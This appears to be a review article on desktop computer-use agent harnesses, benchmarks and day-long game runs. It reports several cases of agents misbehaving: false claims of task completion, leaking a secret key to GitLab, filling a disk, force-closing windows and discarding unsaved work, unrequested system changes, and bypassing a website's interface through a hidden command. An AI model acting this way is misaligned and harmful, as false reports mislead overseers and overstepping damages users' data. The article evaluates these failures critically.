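In one test, an agent using StructAgent had to enter the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet. It declared the task complete after filling in eight, but the final check rejected this claim and the agent entered the other 13. Without StructAgent, the same model left most of the cells blank and pasted a search query into one of them.

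StructAgent raised success rates on OSWorld-Verified for all three models that Wu and colleagues tested:

| Model | Alone | With StructAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.0% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.6% | 62.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 78.9% |

Much of the gain may come from having any good harness. Agent S3, an earlier harness, raised Qwen3.5-27B to 60.2%, only two points below StructAgent. On tasks that span several applications, where a record of progress should be especially useful, Agent S3 scored 54.0% and StructAgent 44.5%. StructAgent's largest gains were in office software, where it also gives the model special commands for editing documents. Wu and colleagues didn't test these commands without the record on the desktop tasks, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

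They tested the verifier separately, on 354 runs by Qwen3.5-27B. A verifier given only screenshots recognised 67% of the completed tasks, and the structured one recognised 81%. But the results imply that roughly a quarter of each verifier's approvals were wrong. The structured checks therefore helped mainly by recognising more of the finished tasks, and did little to make approvals more reliable. When they examined 83 failed runs, they attributed 30% to the verifier, about as many as to the planner or the actor.

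### The openJiuwen harness

Huawei's openJiuwen Team built its harness around a single model, Claude Opus 5. Before the main agent starts, another agent inspects the machine without changing anything. It checks which files and programs exist, selects the relevant rules for each application and writes a briefing. It can declare the task impossible only if it gives evidence.

Throughout the task, the harness keeps the instruction, the application rules and the briefing in the context, but only the latest three screenshots. Before each call to the model, it copies the main part of the briefing to the end of the context, where the model is less likely to overlook it. It removes the copy after the call so that copies don't accumulate.

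The harness also keeps counts that the screen doesn't show. It reminds the model to save after six unsaved edits in the same window. It suggests a new approach when an identical action has failed three times in the same way, and blocks the action after six such failures. Each successful click or key press in a chosen window returns a new picture of that window. The agent can also check a saved file by reading it directly from the disk.

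Claude Opus 5 scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified with this harness, compared with 83.4% for Anthropic's own agent with the same model and a 100-step limit. The limit counted only actions in the graphical interface, not shell commands. The developers wrote most of the harness's general working rules after seeing an agent fail. If those failures occurred on the benchmark's own tasks, part of the gain may not transfer to other work.

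To find out what each mechanism contributed, the team removed them one at a time and ran each version once:

| What the team removed | Tasks | Drop in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Progress tracking and reminders, with only the latest screenshot kept | 93 across several applications | 6.6 points |
| Progress tracking and reminders, with every screenshot kept | The same 93 | 5.5 points |
| Inspection, briefing and preselected application rules | 50 in GIMP and the operating system | 6.0 points |
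| Checks after each action | 49 in GIMP and LibreOffice Writer | 4.1 points |

The best evidence is for progress tracking and reminders. On the 93 tasks across several applications, the full harness beat Anthropic's agent by 12.7 points, and removing the tracking and reminders cut that lead by about half. Keeping every screenshot in memory instead recovered only one point. The team turned off all the reminders together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered.

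Unexpectedly, the initial inspection seems to have helped more by supplying relevant knowledge than by judging whether a task was possible. Without it, the agent still identified all 14 impossible tasks but failed three more feasible ones, two of them because it did not know a convention explained in the preselected rules, such as which folder a user means by "the current directory".

Two tasks succeeded with the checks and failed without them, but neither failure was caused by a missing check. The checks did save money. Without automatic pictures after each action, the agent asked to see the screen 195 times rather than 61 in the GIMP tasks, and the estimated cost rose by 57%.

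### Clicking or writing code

Some of these gains make it unclear why an agent should use a mouse at all. A program can change a thousand spreadsheet cells without clicking on any of them. Agents can work this way without a special connection, by opening a terminal window and typing commands. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that terminal commands and Python scripts also help a lot on the first OSWorld.

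In the most direct comparison, Artificial Analysis gave the leading models code tools instead of a browser for the same office tasks, and they scored two to three points higher at a half to a third of the cost. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 relied mainly on code and used about a quarter as many output tokens as Claude Opus 4.7, though it completed fewer tasks. This comparison is weaker because the two models differ in other ways.

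The usual argument for working through the screen is that code isn't always an option. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* points out that most software is built for people, and that much of it has no API, an interface through which other programs can control it. The openJiuwen Team doesn't estimate how much software lacks one. Its own agent uses code when the result is stored in a file and the graphical interface when an open application must hold the result. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a similar combination for OSWorld 2.0.

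Code can also produce the wrong kind of result. Besides overwriting the row in the purchase-order spreadsheet, GPT-5.5 turned an animated slide into a series of pictures when the task required objects that the user could still edit. Agents that use code also still need to see what they are editing. In one task, an agent had to black out every spider in a 19-second game video. It wrote a suitable video-editing command with 14 black boxes, but put one on the right when the spider was on the left. Another box covered too much of the background, and the run scored 0.69.

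*Computer use is far from solved* (2026), by Steelman Labs, a startup that builds models for operating interfaces, argues that agents write code mainly because they can't use a mouse and keyboard as well as a person. It gives the example of a hotel booking from OSWorld 2.0 in which GPT-5.5 read the website's source code, found a hidden command and sent it directly. Yuan and colleagues report that the model did this after repeated trouble with a moving advertisement and unresponsive buttons.

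Steelman Labs claims that agents bypassed the interface in most OSWorld 2.0 tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 72 of 216 runs (33%) by the benchmark's narrower count. The high scores on office tasks also show that the best models of late 2026 can handle ordinary buttons and menus well. The argument that agents struggle to control interfaces is stronger for those that move, such as the hotel site's advertisement, because a slow agent may click where a button used to be.

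### Damage on a real computer

An agent that makes a mistake on a desktop can lose or expose the user's own data, whereas in a game it may lose its character's equipment. Yuan and colleagues added checks for harmful side effects to some of their tasks, using test machines and fake credentials.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a machine-learning project and upload the code to GitLab, a code-hosting site. One file contained a secret key for another online service. The agent saw the key, treated it as an ordinary part of the program and uploaded it. In another run, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk.

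GPT-5.5 put unsaved work at risk while making a presentation. When LibreOffice became unstable, the agent repeatedly used a command that closes every LibreOffice window, including any with unrelated documents. LibreOffice later displayed an option to recover what had been open, but the agent clicked "Discard" and then confirmed the choice in a second prompt.

Forced closures like these occurred in 11 of GPT-5.5's 108 runs and 12 of Claude Opus 4.7's. Claude Opus 4.7 also changed system-level settings or software in 35 runs, compared with 6 for GPT-5.5. Such changes aren't always harmful, and only some tasks had checks for side effects, so these counts don't give an overall rate of damage.

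A better completion score wouldn't necessarily reveal the damage either. The run that exposed the secret key received full marks for the task.

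## Records of runs that lasted a day or more

Desktop benchmarks test an agent on many tasks, most of which take a person a few minutes to a few hours. Most evidence about longer work comes from games, where developers or enthusiasts recorded single runs from start to finish.

### What one run can show

One successful run shows that an agent can complete a task but gives little information about how reliably it does so. If a developer's only attempt succeeds, the true success rate is unlikely to be very low, because an agent with a 5% success rate would fail 19 times in 20. But a success would be unsurprising whether the true rate was 40% or 95%.

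A developer would need 29 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 90% of the time. For a game that takes 23.7 hours, that is 687 hours of play, or almost a month on one computer. Similarly, one failed run doesn't show that the task is beyond the agent.

The value of a record also depends on the answers to some basic questions:

- What did the agent receive, and how did it act? An agent that reads exact positions from the game avoids most of the difficulty of 3D vision.
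- Had it trained on this game? Its training data may include recordings of people playing the same missions.
- How many attempts did the developers make? One success in one attempt is better evidence than one success in twenty.
- Did anyone help, for example by moving a stuck character or suggesting a plan?
- How difficult was the game set to be, and what did the agent lose when its character died?
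- How much did the run cost? Other researchers are less likely to repeat an expensive run.

### From ten seconds to five hours

The first version of SIMA (2024) worked mostly on tasks that took about ten seconds. Cradle, an agent built from general models, could play missions of up to about an hour. Cradle works entirely from screenshots and acts by keyboard and mouse, so *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* describes it as a computer-use system that also solves games.

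In November 2025, Cradle's successor Lumine completed the five-hour main storyline of Mondstadt, the first region in Genshin Impact. *Lumine* also reports that the agent completed 100-minute missions in Wuthering Waves and the five-hour first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail without having trained on either game. Both games use quest markers much like those in Genshin Impact. Fights in Honkai: Star Rail are turn-based, which removes most of the time pressure.

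These lengths measure different things. The first SIMA's developers calculated its success rate over many short tasks, whereas Lumine's five hours is the length of a storyline it finished.

### Lumine 2's completed stories

A team led by Weihao Tan of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore released the agent Lumine 2 in December 2026. It played in real time with a keyboard and mouse, using only the screen as input. It finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077, a role-playing game set in a futuristic city, in 23.7 hours, and that of Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23 hours. Zou calls it the first agent known to complete the main storylines of modern big-budget games.

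Lumine 2 chooses an action every 200 milliseconds, or about 427,000 decisions in 23.7 hours. To have a 50% chance of making that many decisions without an unrecoverable mistake, an agent could average only about one such mistake per 615,000 decisions. Lumine 2 almost certainly makes ordinary mistakes far more often than that, so most of them must have been harmless or repairable.

Lumine 2 trained on more than 10,000 hours of gameplay from 134 games. This data did not include the Cyberpunk 2077 expansion Phantom Liberty, but the agent also completed the expansion's main storyline. This is good evidence that the agent can handle unfamiliar missions, but weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar controls, because the expansion uses the same movement, weapons and menus as the main game.

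Lumine 2 also completed the Mondstadt storyline from a fresh account, in 14.3 hours. A new player in Genshin Impact has to raise the account's level before later parts of the story unlock, which can add hours of other activities, so the longer time doesn't necessarily mean that Lumine 2 played the missions more slowly than the original Lumine.

Results in other games are harder to interpret. According to Faisal, the developers evaluated Lumine 2 on 35 games, 14 of them absent from its training, and it made hours of progress in each. In World of Warcraft, for example, its character reached level 31 in 21 hours. Hours of progress don't show whether the agent could finish a game or how often it got stuck. According to the headline of a Japanese news report, *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる。でも性能は作品によりけり、結構ドジな一面も* (Kaneko, 2026), the agent's performance depends on the game and it can be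 rather clumsy.

The most important missing figures are the numbers of attempts and retries. Faisal notes that the published material gives completion times but no retry counts or success rates for each game. The Cyberpunk 2077 run could therefore be a typical result or the best of several attempts.

Faisal also compares the 23.7 hours with the 27.3 hours that an average player needs, according to the website HowLongToBeat. This suggests that the agent did not spend most of the run stuck, but it is an imperfect measure of skill because people may stop to explore or listen to dialogue that an agent can skip.

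### Why Lumine 2 still fails

Zou's analysis attributes Lumine 2's recurring failures to multimodal memory and in-context learning, and no longer primarily to low-level control.

A person who lost to an enemy five times by standing too close would probably keep more distance on the sixth attempt. Lumine 2 can do the same only if its context still contains the defeats and it draws the right lesson from them. Its longer memory covers several minutes, so after a long detour it may return to the fight with no record of having lost.

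This analysis applies to an agent with extensive gameplay training, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that general models still have trouble with control in fast games. Cyberpunk 2077 and Spider-Man 2 both have several difficulty settings, and a player can survive more missed shots and late dodges on the easier ones. An agent with the same control might fail much more often on the hardest.

Lumine 2's developers released its weights, training recipe and 8,788 hours of gameplay data, so other researchers can measure what the single runs leave out. Training took 256 data-centre graphics cards, but the agent can play on one consumer card. Faisal reports a warning in the model card that matters for day-long runs: Lumine 2 sends its key presses and clicks to the whole operating system, so they can affect programs other than the game.

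### Markers and checkpoints

Story games reduce the planning a player has to do. Genshin Impact and Cyberpunk 2077 both display the current objective and mark its location, and Cyberpunk 2077 also draws a route on the map. Its objective changes once the player has completed it, which helps the player verify that the goal was met. An agent filling in an expense claim gets no such signal when it attaches the right receipt.

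Checkpoints reduce the progress lost to a mistake. The game saves automatically, and a player whose character dies can continue from a recent save with the equipment they had at that point. Suppose a mission contains four fights and the agent has a 20% chance of winning each one. It will need 20 fights on average to finish the mission if it can restart from the fight it lost, and about 780 if every loss sends it back to the first fight.

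Checkpoints can also hide how often an agent failed. Many games store the playing time in the save file, so loading an earlier save also turns back the game's clock. A completion time taken from that clock would leave out the time spent on failed attempts, which an ordinary clock would include.

Reloading helps less when the agent keeps making the same mistake. An agent that hasn't worked out how to open a door will face the same door after every reload. To get past it, the agent has to remember what it tried and choose something else, which depends on the two abilities Zou identifies as weak.

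In 2026, an AI enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play through the whole of the puzzle game Portal. Much of the game's story is divided into separate test chambers, so the player usually has to solve only one self-contained problem at a time. tbreak reports that the run lasted almost 24 hours but included only about two hours of active play, because the game paused while the model was thinking. The model made 3,336 tool calls, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. That is an average of about one call every two seconds of play, or every 26 seconds of real time.

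The Portal run shows that a general model can work through a long series of 3D puzzles when it has time to think, but the run reveals little about real-time control. The model also received the player's coordinates, so it didn't have to work out its position from the picture alone. The calls would have cost $571.18 at OpenAI's usual prices, but CozyBlaze's $200 subscription covered them.

### GPT-6 Astra's 141 hours in Minecraft

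Minecraft's survival mode gives a player much less help. A list of achievements hints at what to do next, but no marker leads to the next objective. When a character dies, it normally drops everything it was carrying and reappears at its bed or at the world's starting point. The player can't return to a save from just before the mistake.

In September 2026, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, had GPT-6 Astra play Minecraft for 141 hours (almost six days) through ordinary computer use. The agent made good progress early on, but then lost key items in an explosion and spent hours farming potatoes.

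Explosions in Minecraft can destroy items lying on the ground, so a player may have to gather the materials and make the items again. In a story game, the agent could have loaded a save from a few minutes earlier. Potatoes provide the food a player needs before a long expedition, but growing more doesn't replace lost equipment.

GPT-6 Astra often gave up early in LiveCraft but kept playing for much longer in the Vals AI run. Different instructions or a different harness may explain this. It still stalled for a long time during the Vals AI run, even though it kept playing.

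### Four Gemini agents in Minecraft

In October 2026, Faldor and colleagues described how four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon defeated the Ender Dragon in Minecraft. The run took 27 hours and 14 minutes, during which the agents wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times. A person typically needs about 45 hours to finish the game, while the four agents' combined playing time was about 109 hours.

These agents acted by writing short JavaScript programs rather than by using a screen, keyboard and mouse. The programs used Mineflayer, an open-source library that can make a Minecraft character walk, dig, craft or attack. Each program returned text about the character's position, health and surroundings, which the agent used to write the next one. Mineflayer also reports blocks hidden behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state, and an add-on finds routes around obstacles. The agents therefore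 avoided most of the work of seeing in 3D and controlling a character.

This run was the researchers' first launch, so they did not choose it from a series of attempts. They gave the agents a one-paragraph objective and no game strategy, and nobody intervened during play. The difficulty was set to Easy, which reduces damage from monsters and prevents characters from starving to death. The four players' model calls up to the victory cost about $520 at Google's introductory prices. The server log records the victory, and the researchers kept every program and its output.

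The model already knew a great deal about Minecraft from its training data. The team was also lucky that one agent found 55 blocks of lava in a village, which helped them build a portal to the Nether in less than two hours. In another randomly generated world, finding lava might have taken much longer.

Two community projects had also reported defeating the dragon with AI. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent used 37 high-level Minecraft tools on Normal difficulty. The other used a fixed world and Peaceful difficulty, where most hostile monsters don't appear. Together, the three results are better evidence than any one alone that agents can finish Minecraft through special software, but they don't provide a success rate because each project used different tools and rules.

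### How retries and shared notes made up for failures

About 22% of the Gemini agents' programs ended in an error, and each character died about once every 11 minutes. The team could still make progress because deaths rarely undid its work. Chests, bridges and portals stayed in place, and three other characters could continue while one returned from its bed.

Teammates could also recover lost items. One agent drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender needed for the final portal. Dropped items disappear after a few minutes, so two agents sent a third the exact location and the deadline. The third agent collected all twelve with two and a half minutes left. A single agent would have had to respawn at its bed and travel back for them.

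Retries are most useful when a failure does little harm and the agent can learn from it. The agents used what they learned from failed attempts to improve later ones.

The four agents recorded these lessons in shared notes, which listed the locations of chests and dangers, problems in Mineflayer, and ways around those problems. After 19 minutes, one agent warned the others about a fault in the crafting function. All four later used a small piece of code that avoided the fault, in a total of 655 programs.

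The notes also kept information from being lost during compaction, because the instructions told agents to save anything they would still need, such as unfinished work and next steps.

Working as a team also helped the agents check whether they had met their goals. One second after burning to death, one agent reported that it was returning with twelve blaze powder, a material needed for the Eyes of Ender. A teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. Another agent's program announced a success that had not happened, and the agent corrected the message two minutes later.

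The team was inefficient even with notes and retries. It opened the portal to the dragon after 13 hours and 17 minutes, then needed almost 14 more hours to win. The dragon killed the agents 69 times. About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed out that crystals on tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health, and found a way to reach them by stacking dirt. The team destroyed all ten crystals over the next 4 hours and 40 minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

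Minecraft players have known for years that the crystals restore the dragon's health. The model probably learned this in training but didn't use it, so working out why the dragon kept healing would have helped more than further practice at fighting it.

The death count is also an imperfect measure of mistakes. When the dragon got stuck, all four agents deliberately jumped into the void to return to their beds, as human players also do. This emptied the area and let the dragon reset.

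### Comparing the runs

| | Lumine 2 in Cyberpunk 2077 | GPT-6 Astra in Minecraft | Four Gemini 4 Argon agents in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information received | Screen images | Ordinary computer screen | Text from inside the game |
| Way of acting | Keyboard and mouse | Ordinary computer use | JavaScript programs |
| Special training on gameplay | More than 10,000 hours across many games | None | None |
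| Help with planning | Objectives and markers | No story missions | No story missions |
| After a death | Return to a recent save | Return to a bed or starting point | Return to a bed or starting point, with help from teammates |
| Length | 23.7 hours | 141 hours | 27 hours 14 minutes |
| Outcome | Main story completed | Early progress, then a long setback | Dragon defeated |

These runs differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. Even in the two Minecraft runs, only the Gemini agents had exact information, ready-made movement commands and three teammates each. LiveCraft provides better evidence about the first two advantages because it changed the view and the controls while keeping the models and tasks the same.

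Lumine 2's run is the only one of the three in which an agent finished a game using the screen, keyboard and mouse. A researcher could test how much markers and checkpoints helped by hiding the markers in Cyberpunk 2077 or making the agent restart a whole mission after each death. Running Lumine 2 in LiveCraft would test it without story missions and allow a comparison with the general models that solved none of the 29 tasks through the screen.

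Repeating the Gemini team's run 29 times would cost about $15,000 at the same prices. Using a different random world each time would also show how much the agents depended on finding lava so close to home.
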